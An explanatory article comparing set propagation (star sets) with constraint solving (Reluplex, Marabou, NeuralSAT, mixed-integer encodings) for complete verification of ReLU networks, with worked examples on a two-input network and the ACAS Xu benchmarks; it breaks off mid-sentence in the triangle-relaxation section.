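# Set propagation versus constraint solving for complete neural network verification

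## What does it take to verify a ReLU network completely?

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network never produces a specified kind of bad output on a given set of inputs, or finding an input on which it does. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists, because a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, and even a million tests leave nearly all of them unchecked. A verifier reasons about the whole set at once. A *complete* verifier reaches the correct verdict on every instance, given unlimited time and memory. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes the requirement as either producing an input that breaks the specification or proving that none exists.

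Researchers have built complete verifiers in two main ways. Set propagation passes the entire input set through the network, layer by layer, to compute the exact set of outputs the network can produce. Constraint solving treats the network as a system of constraints and searches for a single input that violates the property being checked. Both work on the same geometric object, whose shape determines most of what is easy or hard for each method.

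### The network, the property and the two verdicts

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the vector v from the layer before it, computes Wv + b with a constant weight matrix W and a constant bias vector b, and then applies an "activation function" to every entry of the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so each neuron is either active, passing its input z on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so the final values can be negative.

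Verification adds an input set and a property. The input set is often a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper bound, and more generally a polytope, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. The property specifies a forbidden region of outputs, also with linear inequalities. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) instead states the problem as an implication: if x lies in the input set, then f(x) lies in an allowed set Y. The forbidden region is then everything outside Y. For an image classifier, the input set might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in every pixel, and the forbidden region all outputs in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. That region has one piece per wrong label, and a verifier has to rule out every piece.

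The property holds if no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. Any input that does is a counterexample, and the property is then violated. Tools often print "sat" and "unsat" instead. In the annual competition for these tools, a specification describes a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so "sat" there means that the property is violated. Some papers use the two words in the opposite sense, so they are best avoided.

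Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it *complete* if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Termination, which means finishing after finitely many steps, is a separate requirement. A verifier that meets all these conditions always eventually gives the right answer.

These definitions assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but most tools compute in floating point. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete verifier of the same name that gave up exact arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error at intervals and repaired its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample could refute another tool's proof only if its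 input met the specification exactly and a reference run of the network produced an output in the forbidden region, with no tolerance. Counterexamples whose outputs missed the region by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's verdict. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of a case very close to the boundary can still change with the numerical details of the run.

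### Why the network comes in flat pieces

A network without ReLUs would be easy to verify. Each layer would be an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and a chain of affine maps is also affine, so the whole network would reduce to one formula, Ax + c, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) points out.

With the ReLUs back in place, the network is still affine locally. An *activation pattern* records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Under a fixed pattern, each active ReLU is the identity and each inactive one is the constant zero, so the network is a single affine function. The inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*. Each ReLU adds one linear inequality (its input is at least zero if active, at most zero if inactive), so the region is a polytope whenever the input set is one. On a border between two regions, both affine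 functions give the same value, so the network's graph is a continuous surface made of flat pieces.

A network with two inputs is small enough to show all of this. Let x1 and x2 range over [-1, 1], let

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2,

and let the output be y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 - x2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square, and they cut it into four triangles that meet at the origin.

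| z1 | z2 | Corners of the triangle | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, -1) | 2·x1 | [0, 2] |
| active | inactive | (0, 0), (1, 1), (-1, 1) | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] |
| inactive | active | (0, 0), (1, -1), (-1, -1) | x1 - x2 | [0, 2] |
| inactive | inactive | (0, 0), (-1, 1), (-1, -1) | 0 | 0 |

The true range of y is thus [0, 2].

Interval bounds take less computation but are less precise, because they track only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Here z1 and z2 both lie in [-2, 2], so each ReLU lies in [0, 2] and the sum lies in [0, 4]. These bounds are correct, but they ignore that z1 and z2 both depend on x2. The sum cannot reach 4, because z1 equals 2 only when x2 is 1, and z2 equals 2 only when x2 is -1. The interval [0, 4] is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot.

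If the property now forbids all outputs of 2.5 or more, interval bounds cannot settle whether y satisfies it, because 2.5 lies inside [0, 4]. A method that relied on them alone would be incomplete, because it would have to return "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist. The table settles the question, but only because someone could draw all four regions. A program needs a procedure that works even when the regions cannot be drawn.

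### What a linear program can settle

The basic tool for such a procedure is the linear program. Solving one means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function over all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or, in the simpler form, checking only whether any such point exists. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and practical solvers handle very large ones.

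Within one linear region, a verifier can bound the output and check a property with linear programming. In the second row of the table, the region is the set of points with x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 - x2 ≤ 0 and both inputs between -1 and 1, and on it y equals x1 + x2. Maximising y under these constraints gives 2, at the corner (1, 1). To check a property, the verifier adds the inequalities of the forbidden region and checks whether any point satisfies all the constraints. The solver returns such a point as a counterexample if one exists; otherwise, the property holds throughout the linear region.

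A linear program cannot express "z1 ≥ 0 and the output is z1, *or* z1 ≤ 0 and the output is 0", because its constraints all apply at once. The verifier has to choose a case for each ReLU first, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases.

The verifier can often settle most of those choices without splitting into cases. If it can show that a neuron's input stays above zero on the whole input set, the neuron is always active and the verifier can replace it with the identity. If the input stays below zero, the neuron is always inactive and the verifier can replace it with zero. Only an *unstable neuron*, one whose input can be positive or negative on the input set, requires a case distinction. Both neurons in the small network are unstable. If the box shrinks to x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [-0.4, 0.4], however, z1 and z2 both lie in [0.1, 1.4]. Both neurons are then always active,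 y equals 2·x1, and a single linear program covers the whole box.

Stability therefore depends on the input set as much as on the network. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier method that examined only neighbourhoods small enough for every ReLU to keep one mode. This reduced verification to a linear program, but the method did not cover larger input sets. In their own experiments, after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting tighter bounds often fixed the modes of all the others. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, which leads the verifier to split on it unnecessarily.

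### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Deciding whether some input in the set leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

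Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show hardness, the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options (a variable or its negation). A clause is satisfied if at least one of its options is true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's options, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c) equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. Summing these expressions over all the clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses.

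A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude values like 0.3. The original proof used a small sub-network that was meant to admit only values within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that it also admits 2ε. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The competition uses a similar encoding to catch bugs. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of 100 such networks, half of them built from satisfiable formulas, so the right verdict is known before any tool runs.

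The proof that the problem belongs to NP is more useful to a verifier's designer than the proof that it is NP-hard. The original argument used the violating input as the certificate but did not show that it has few enough digits to check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. So the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the pattern, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Other restrictions on the architecture help less, since the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

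Unless P = NP, no set propagation algorithm can compute the exact set of outputs in polynomial time for every network, and no search strategy for constraint solving can finish in polynomial time on every instance.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give a sharper result in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The brute-force method visits every linear region, and its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ-1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. They prove that no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time). The number of inputs appears in the exponent, which helps explain why exact methods have mostly been used on networks with few inputs.

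Soltanalian studied theoretically whether hard instances depend on weights that line up too precisely to occur in practice, by adding random noise to every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless all of NP has efficient randomised algorithms, which few complexity theorists believe. But the theorem lets an adversary pick the starting network, so it does not show that networks trained on real data are usually hard to verify. We can only learn how those networks behave from experiments.

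### The ACAS Xu networks

Many of those experiments use small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft whether to turn. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern on certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues tested an early prototype made up of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs. The outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues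 wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. The competition still uses the set, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

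### Two ways to look

There are two ways to verify an ACAS Xu network, as with the two-input one. The first is to compute every output the network can reach and then check whether any of them is forbidden. Tools that do this pass sets of values through the network in a compact form, commonly as star sets. For the small network, this means working out the whole range of y before checking it against 2.5. The second is to assume that y is at least 2.5 and search for an x1 and x2 that make it so. SMT solvers, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound all search this way, until they find such a pair or rule out every case.

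## How does set propagation reach a verdict?

Passing a whole set through the network works only if a computer can represent the set after every layer. It is not obvious that it can, because ReLUs fold polytopes, and the result is usually not a polytope.

### Unions of polytopes stay unions of polytopes

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that if the set entering a ReLU layer is a finite union of polytopes, the set leaving it is one too. The affine part of the layer causes no difficulty, since an affine map turns a polytope into another polytope. For the ReLUs, Xiang and colleagues cut each polytope wherever some coordinate is zero. In a layer with n neurons this gives at most 2^n pieces, one for each combination of signs, and on each piece the ReLUs act as a linear map:

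- If all coordinates are positive, the piece stays as it is.
- If no coordinate is positive, the whole piece collapses to the origin.
- If the signs are mixed, the positive coordinates stay and the others become zero, which flattens the piece.

A linear map also turns polytopes into polytopes, so the pieces together form a finite union again, and the same argument applies to the next layer. (The 2017 formula for the mixed case leaves out the flattening. Liu and colleagues write it correctly, as multiplication by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The theorem holds either way.)

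The final union contains every output the network can produce and no others, so checking it against the forbidden region always settles the property.

Xiang and colleagues tried set propagation on a random network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, and two outputs. The input set was a cube. The first layer produced 20 polytopes and the last hidden layer 1,250, far fewer than the 2^49 possible sign combinations. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 inputs from a grid, and every output fell inside the computed set.

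### Why polytopes are awkward to store

Xiang and colleagues stored each polytope as a list of inequalities, Ax ≤ b. Cutting a polytope along a plane then only means adding an inequality to the list. Affine maps are much harder, because the list constrains the layer's input x and the program has to compute a list that constrains its output, y = Wx + w. If W is invertible, the program can solve for x and substitute. Otherwise, the computational complexity is exponential in the dimension, according to *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019).

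Neural networks contain many non-invertible maps. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network, for example, maps 50 values to 5. Exact propagation also sets a coordinate to zero at every inactive neuron, which cannot be inverted because the old value is lost. The cut itself takes little computation, but one side of every cut must then go through a non-invertible map, which takes a lot.

The usual workaround is to convert the inequalities into a list of vertices, map each vertex, and convert back to inequalities, as Liu and colleagues do in their implementation. The conversions are slow because one list can be far longer than the other. For example, a box in d dimensions needs 2d inequalities but has 2^d vertices.

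A program could also keep the vertices throughout. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) do this in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, and an affine map then takes one matrix-vector product per vertex. Cuts are hard, though, because new vertices appear where an edge of the polytope crosses the cutting plane, so the program has to know which pairs of vertices share an edge. Zago and colleagues test every pair by solving a small mixed-integer program that checks whether the pair's midpoint is a weighted average of the vertices with at least one member of the pair left out. If it is, the two do not share an edge. The method in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) stores the polytope's face lattice, a record of how its vertices, edges and higher-dimensional faces fit together. Affine maps move the vertices but do not change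 this record.

### Star sets

Most exact tools in this family now use a different form, which Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, brought over from the analysis of large linear systems. A star set is a set of the form

{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

Here c is a fixed vector called the centre, the columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors, and α is a vector of coefficients, one per column. The coefficients must satisfy Cα ≤ d. Any bounded polytope Cx ≤ d is a star set with c = 0 and V equal to the identity matrix, so α = x.

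To apply a layer's weights W and biases b to every point of the star, the program expands

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

An affine layer changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. This works whether or not W is invertible. In a middle layer of an ACAS Xu network, W is a 50 × 50 matrix and V has 50 rows and 5 columns, so the operation takes about 15,000 multiplications.

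Cuts are just as simple. To keep only the points x of the star that satisfy h·x ≤ g, where h is a fixed vector and g a number, the program substitutes x = c + Vα and gets

(h·V)α ≤ g - h·c,

which is one more linear inequality on α. It appends this to the list and changes nothing else.

A ReLU at an unstable neuron combines a cut with a map. Write c_i for the i-th entry of c and V_i for the i-th row of V, so that the input to neuron i is c_i + V_i α. The program makes two copies of the star:

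- The active copy gains the constraint c_i + V_i α ≥ 0 and keeps its c and V.
- The inactive copy gains the constraint c_i + V_i α ≤ 0, and the program sets c_i and every entry of V_i to zero.

Tran and colleagues illustrate this with the square in which both coordinates run from -1 to 1. After a ReLU on the horizontal coordinate, the right half of the square is unchanged and the left half has collapsed onto a segment of the vertical axis. Points where the coordinate is exactly zero belong to both copies, which does no harm, because both give them the same value. (The documentation of NNV, the tool that Tran and colleagues built, describes the inactive copy as having a zeroed column, in VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*. It is the row that belongs to the neuron.)

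| Operation | Polytope as inequalities | Polytope as vertices | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Exponential in the dimension if W is not invertible | One matrix-vector product per vertex | Compute Wc + b and WV |
| Cut along a plane | Add one inequality | Find the edges that cross the plane | Add one inequality on α |
| Range of one coordinate | Two linear programs | Compare the vertices | Two linear programs |

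If the input star has c = 0 and V equal to the identity, α is the network's original input at every layer. In each star, the constraints on α then define a part of the input set, and c and V define the affine function that the network computes on that part. By the last layer, these parts are the linear regions described in the previous section.

### Where the linear programs come in

Mapping and splitting stars takes only arithmetic. The verifier has to solve linear programs when it needs to determine a property of a star, which happens in two situations.

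Before each ReLU, the verifier checks whether the neuron is unstable on the current star. It solves two linear programs to find the minimum and maximum of c_i + V_i α subject to Cα ≤ d, and splits the star only if the two results lie on opposite sides of zero.

The program also solves linear programs at the end, to check whether any output star intersects the forbidden region. It solves one for each pair of a star and a piece of the region.

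These problems are small because their variables are the coefficients α. An ACAS Xu network has five of these, even in layers with 50 neurons. Each split adds one constraint. Tran and colleagues calculate that a final check involves at most N + p + s constraints, where N is the number of neurons, p the number of inequalities defining the input set, and s the number defining the forbidden region. For ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons and a box of ten inequalities, this limit is a few more than 310.

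Without shortcuts, however, a single star needs 100 linear programs to get through one 50-neuron layer. Tran and colleagues found that building the output set took about 95% of the verification time on the ACAS Xu networks they tested, and the final checks took the rest.

Much of the later work on the method has gone into avoiding linear programs. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) carry one concrete point through the network along with each star. If this point has a positive value at neuron i, the neuron can be positive, so only its minimum needs to be computed. That leaves one linear program instead of two, except in the rare case where the value is exactly zero.

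Their next shortcut uses a zonotope, which is like a star except that α ranges over a plain box. The program can compute the range of any coordinate of a zonotope with a simple sum. It cannot cut a zonotope exactly, so it leaves the cuts out, and the zonotope over-approximates the star. If the zonotope's range for a coordinate lies on one side of zero, so does the star's, and no linear program is necessary. Otherwise the program uses the star. With both shortcuts, Bak and colleagues settled about 145 of 180 ACAS Xu instances within ten minutes each on a laptop, up from about 120.

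They gained a little more by testing all the neurons of a layer right after the affine map, before any splits. A neuron that is stable on a star is also stable on every piece the program later cuts from it, so one early test can replace many later ones. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a related shortcut in which the tool first estimates each coordinate's range from the ranges of the coefficients alone.

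### The whole algorithm

The procedure below combines these steps for an input polytope Cx ≤ d and a forbidden region made up of pieces of the form Gy ≤ g.

```
stars = [ (c = 0, V = identity, C, d) ]

for each layer with weights W and biases b:
    replace every star (c, V, C, d) by (Wc + b, WV, C, d)

    if the layer has ReLUs:
        for each neuron i:
            next = []
            for each star (c, V, C, d) in stars:
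                lo = minimum of c_i + V_i α subject to Cα <= d     # linear program
                hi = maximum of c_i + V_i α subject to Cα <= d     # linear program
                if lo >= 0:
                    add the star to next unchanged
                else if hi <= 0:
                    set c_i and V_i to zero, add the star to next
                else:
                    add a copy with the constraint c_i + V_i α >= 0
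                    add a copy with the constraint c_i + V_i α <= 0,
                        and with c_i and V_i then set to zero
            stars = next

for each star (c, V, C, d) in stars:
    for each piece Gy <= g of the forbidden region:
        if some α satisfies Cα <= d and G(c + Vα) <= g:            # linear program
            return "violated", with α as the counterexample

return "holds"
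```

The algorithm always stops, because the network has finitely many neurons and each one at most doubles the number of stars. In practice, the number stays far below that limit on many networks. Every step is exact apart from rounding errors. Bak and colleagues did not account for these, mostly because they knew of no fast linear programming solver that rounded its results in the safe direction.

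Tran and colleagues compute the ranges once per layer for each incoming star and reuse them after every split. This requires fewer linear programs but can produce empty stars, since a neuron that was unstable on the whole star may be stable on one half of it. VeriVITAL's NNV documentation therefore recommends an extra linear program to detect empty stars early. The stars are independent, so Tran and colleagues process them in parallel. Bak and colleagues follow one star to the output before starting the next, which lets the program stop as soon as it finds a violation.

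Layers change c and V, and splits add constraints, but a given α always refers to the same input. If the final linear program finds an α whose output is forbidden, the algorithm can therefore recover the violating input by inserting that α into the input star, without inverting the network. If the input star starts with c = 0 and V equal to the identity, α is itself the counterexample. Likewise, all the α that pass the final check give the complete set of violating inputs.

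### The two-input network again

The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) with both inputs between -1 and 1, illustrates every step. The input star has c = (0, 0), the identity matrix as V, and four constraints that keep α1 and α2 between -1 and 1.

The first layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, -1) and no biases. After the affine map, c is still zero and V consists of these two rows, so z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 - α2. Solving two linear programs shows that z1 ranges from -2 to 2. This range crosses zero, so the first neuron is unstable and the star splits in two. The active copy gains the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0. The inactive copy gains the constraint α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and its first row of V becomes (0, 0).

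The program now checks the range of z2 on each copy. It is still -2 to 2 on both, because the points (1, -1) and (-1, 1) lie on the line where the copies meet. The program therefore splits both copies, which makes four stars, each with two coefficients and six constraints. The output layer adds the two coordinates, so the program replaces V with the sum of its rows.

| Constraints gained | Rows of V after the ReLUs | V after the output layer | Output set |
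|---|---|---|---|
| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 - α2 ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, -1) | (2, 0) | [0, 2] |
| α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 - α2 ≤ 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1) | [0, 2] |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 - α2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, -1) | (1, -1) | [0, 2] |
| α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 - α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0) | {0} |

The property forbids outputs of 2.5 or more. On the star in the top row, y equals 2·α1, so a violation would need α1 ≥ 1.25, which is outside the box. The other three checks find no violation either, so the property holds. The run took six linear programs for the ranges and four for the final checks.

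If the property instead forbade outputs of 1.5 or more, the check on the top star would find a solution, such as α = (1, 0). This gives the counterexample x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the network outputs 2.

Checking whether y can reach 3.5 is no easier, although this threshold is further from any value the network can output. The program processes the layers before it considers the property, so it solves the same six linear programs and builds the same four stars, and only the last four checks change. It would do the same for a threshold of 100, which the interval bound of 4 from the previous section rules out immediately. Bak and colleagues saw this on ACAS Xu with property 1, whose limit of 1500 is far above the scores the network produces. Their program explored every path, while a competing tool proved the property quickly from rough bounds. However, a single run of set propagation settles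 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 together, because the stars can be reused for any property on the same input set.

### Which layers it can handle

Exact propagation works for any layer that is affine on each of finitely many polytopes. Fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants after training, are affine everywhere, so they never cause a split. For image networks, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) introduced a star whose centre and basis vectors are images, so convolutions can be applied to them directly. The ReLU step then processes the pixels one at a time and splits as before.

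Max pooling outputs the largest value in a small window. It needs one case for each entry that could be the largest, and linear inequalities describe each case ("this entry is at least as large as that one").

Other activation functions need only small changes to the split. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives the details for several of them. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant γ, so the split multiplies c_i and V_i by γ in the inactive copy instead of setting them to zero, as it would for an ordinary ReLU. Hard tanh, which cuts its input off at a lower and an upper limit, and the similar hard sigmoid can each produce three copies. The unit step, which jumps from one constant to another, produces two. Antal and colleagues also point out that the exact method works unchanged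 on input sets that extend to infinity, although their implementation does not support them.

Exact set propagation with polytopes cannot handle the ordinary sigmoid and tanh, because they are curved. A single sigmoid neuron would not be a problem, since it maps an interval to an interval. But if two sigmoid neurons receive the inputs t and 2t, their outputs trace a curved arc as t varies, and no finite union of polytopes equals a curved arc. For these functions, Tran and colleagues list only over-approximate analysis in NNV.

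Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, is also curved. This seldom matters at the end of a network, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order, and a verifier can use the scores directly to check a property that depends only on which label scores highest. The verifier cannot skip a softmax between two hidden layers this way.

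## How does constraint solving reach a verdict?

Set propagation builds all its stars first and checks the property last. Constraint solving starts from the property, by assuming that some input violates it. For the two-input network and the question of whether y can reach 2.5, this assumption gives a system of constraints:

- -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
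- y = a1 + a2 and y ≥ 2.5

Any solution contains a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds.

Only the ReLU equations are nonlinear, and researchers have handled them in three ways: extending SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic; encoding each ReLU with a binary variable for mixed-integer programming; and writing branch-and-bound programs specifically for neural networks. All three methods search a tree of ReLU cases and use linear reasoning to discard as many branches as possible. They differ in how they analyze each branch and what information they keep after leaving it.

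### Reluplex: repair first, split later

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver has two parts. A SAT solver chooses which statements to treat as true so that the logical formula holds, and a theory solver checks whether those statements can be true together, for example as inequalities on real numbers. A ReLU with input z and output a can be written in this form as "z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0". General-purpose solvers choose a case for one ReLU after another, and there are often too many combinations to search. Katz and colleagues gave four of these solvers eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each query. All eight queries had solutions, but two of the solvers answered none and the other two answered two each.

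Reluplex delays the choice of cases as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm moves one out-of-bounds value at a time back within its bounds, rewriting the equations where necessary so that the value can move. If this pushes another value out of bounds, the algorithm repairs that one next. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when it finds one it cannot repair, which proves that there is no solution.

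Reluplex stores the input z and the output a of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate a = ReLU(z). It repairs these violations along with those of other constraints. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), the absolute value of x. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1, and every variable starts at 0.

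1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises the first of these to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is wrong, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes -0.5, and its output is already 0, as it should be.

All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

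After repairing the same ReLU five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits on it and tries the active and inactive cases separately. It also derives tighter bounds from the equations, which can settle whether other ReLUs are active or inactive without a split. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex rules out the current branch. When the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already followed from the first five, Reluplex undoes the last three together. It answered all eight queries, the slowest in 93 seconds.

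Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a re-implementation of it, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). One of Marabou's improvements is that splits take much less computation. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable s = a - z. Both a and s are always at least zero, the active case is s ≤ 0, and the inactive case is a ≤ 0. A split therefore only changes a bound and adds no new equation, which reduced the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half.

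Marabou no longer uses the Reluplex repair procedure by default. Its replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU and tries to reduce this total to zero. If the total reaches zero, the values describe a real run of the network. Marabou also recomputes the bounds on all neurons at every new node of the search tree.

### Learning from a refuted case

When a plain tree search refutes a branch, it moves on to the next one without recording why the branch failed. Modern SAT solvers record the reason as a *conflict clause*, which rules out the combination of choices responsible. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought this technique to network verification in a tool called NeuralSAT. Reluplex and Marabou had lost it by moving the ReLU cases out of the SAT solver.

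Their example of conflict analysis shows how a clause arises. Suppose NeuralSAT has made six guesses. The third was that neuron 5 is inactive, and the sixth was that neuron 1 is active. It also has four facts about the network and the property:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
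- Neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active.

With these guesses, neurons 3 and 4 would both have to be active, which is impossible. Tracing the contradiction backwards leads only to the third and sixth guesses. NeuralSAT therefore learns the clause

neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 5 is active.

NeuralSAT then returns to the point just after the third guess, where neuron 5 is still inactive, so the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. It never again tries neuron 1 active together with neuron 5 inactive, whatever the states of the other neurons.

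Shorter clauses rule out more activation patterns. A clause with two neurons rules out a quarter of all conceivable patterns, while one with 20 neurons rules out about one in a million. A clause that lists every guess on a branch saves no work unless the search starts over, because a tree search never visits the same branch twice.

Several tools are therefore designed to keep clauses short. *DeepCDCL* (2024), an earlier extension of Marabou, uses linear programs to search for a small set of conflicting constraints. *PICID* (2025), also built on Marabou, analyses the proof that a branch has no solution and keeps only the choices that the proof used. The method in Davis and Wu's *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) collects facts before the search starts. It fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and records which other neurons this fixes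 as active or inactive. It uses these implications to prune branches and shorten clauses. With this method, existing verifiers proved up to 34% more properties.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search, for example after 300 nodes or 50 seconds, and tries the neurons in a different order while keeping the clauses it has learned. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT solve 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in later queries that only narrow it.

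### ReLUs as mixed-integer constraints

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is enough to express a ReLU exactly. Take an unstable neuron with input z and output a, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

- a ≥ z
- a ≥ 0
- a ≤ z - l(1 - δ)
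- a ≤ uδ

The active case is δ = 1. The third inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then ensures that z is not negative. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ u, which is true anyway.

The inactive case is δ = 0. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ 0, so a must be 0, and since a ≥ z, z is not positive. The third becomes a ≤ z - l, which already holds because a is 0 and z is at least l.

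With one δ per unstable neuron, the verification problem becomes a mixed-integer program that a general-purpose commercial solver such as Gurobi can process. The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This *relaxation* is an ordinary linear program. If it has no solution, neither does the original problem. If it has a solution in which some δ is fractional, such as 0.4, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that δ set to 0 and one with it set to 1. Setting δ has the same effect as a case split in Reluplex.

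### The triangle relaxation

The quality of the relaxation decides how much splitting the solver has to do. To find out what the relaxation allows, fix z and look for the largest possible a. The third and fourth inequalities limit it from above. As δ grows, the third limit, z - l + lδ, falls because l is negative, and the fourth, uδ, rises. The best δ is where they meet:

z - l + lδ = uδ, so δ = (z - l)/(u - l).

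Inserting this δ into a ≤ uδ gives

a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle in the plane of z and a, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower sides. The relaxation also allows every point inside the triangle, though the neuron cannot produce any of them.

The triangle's area is half of u times -l, so it shrinks quickly as the bounds get tighter. In the small network both neurons have l = -2 and u = 2, and the upper side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

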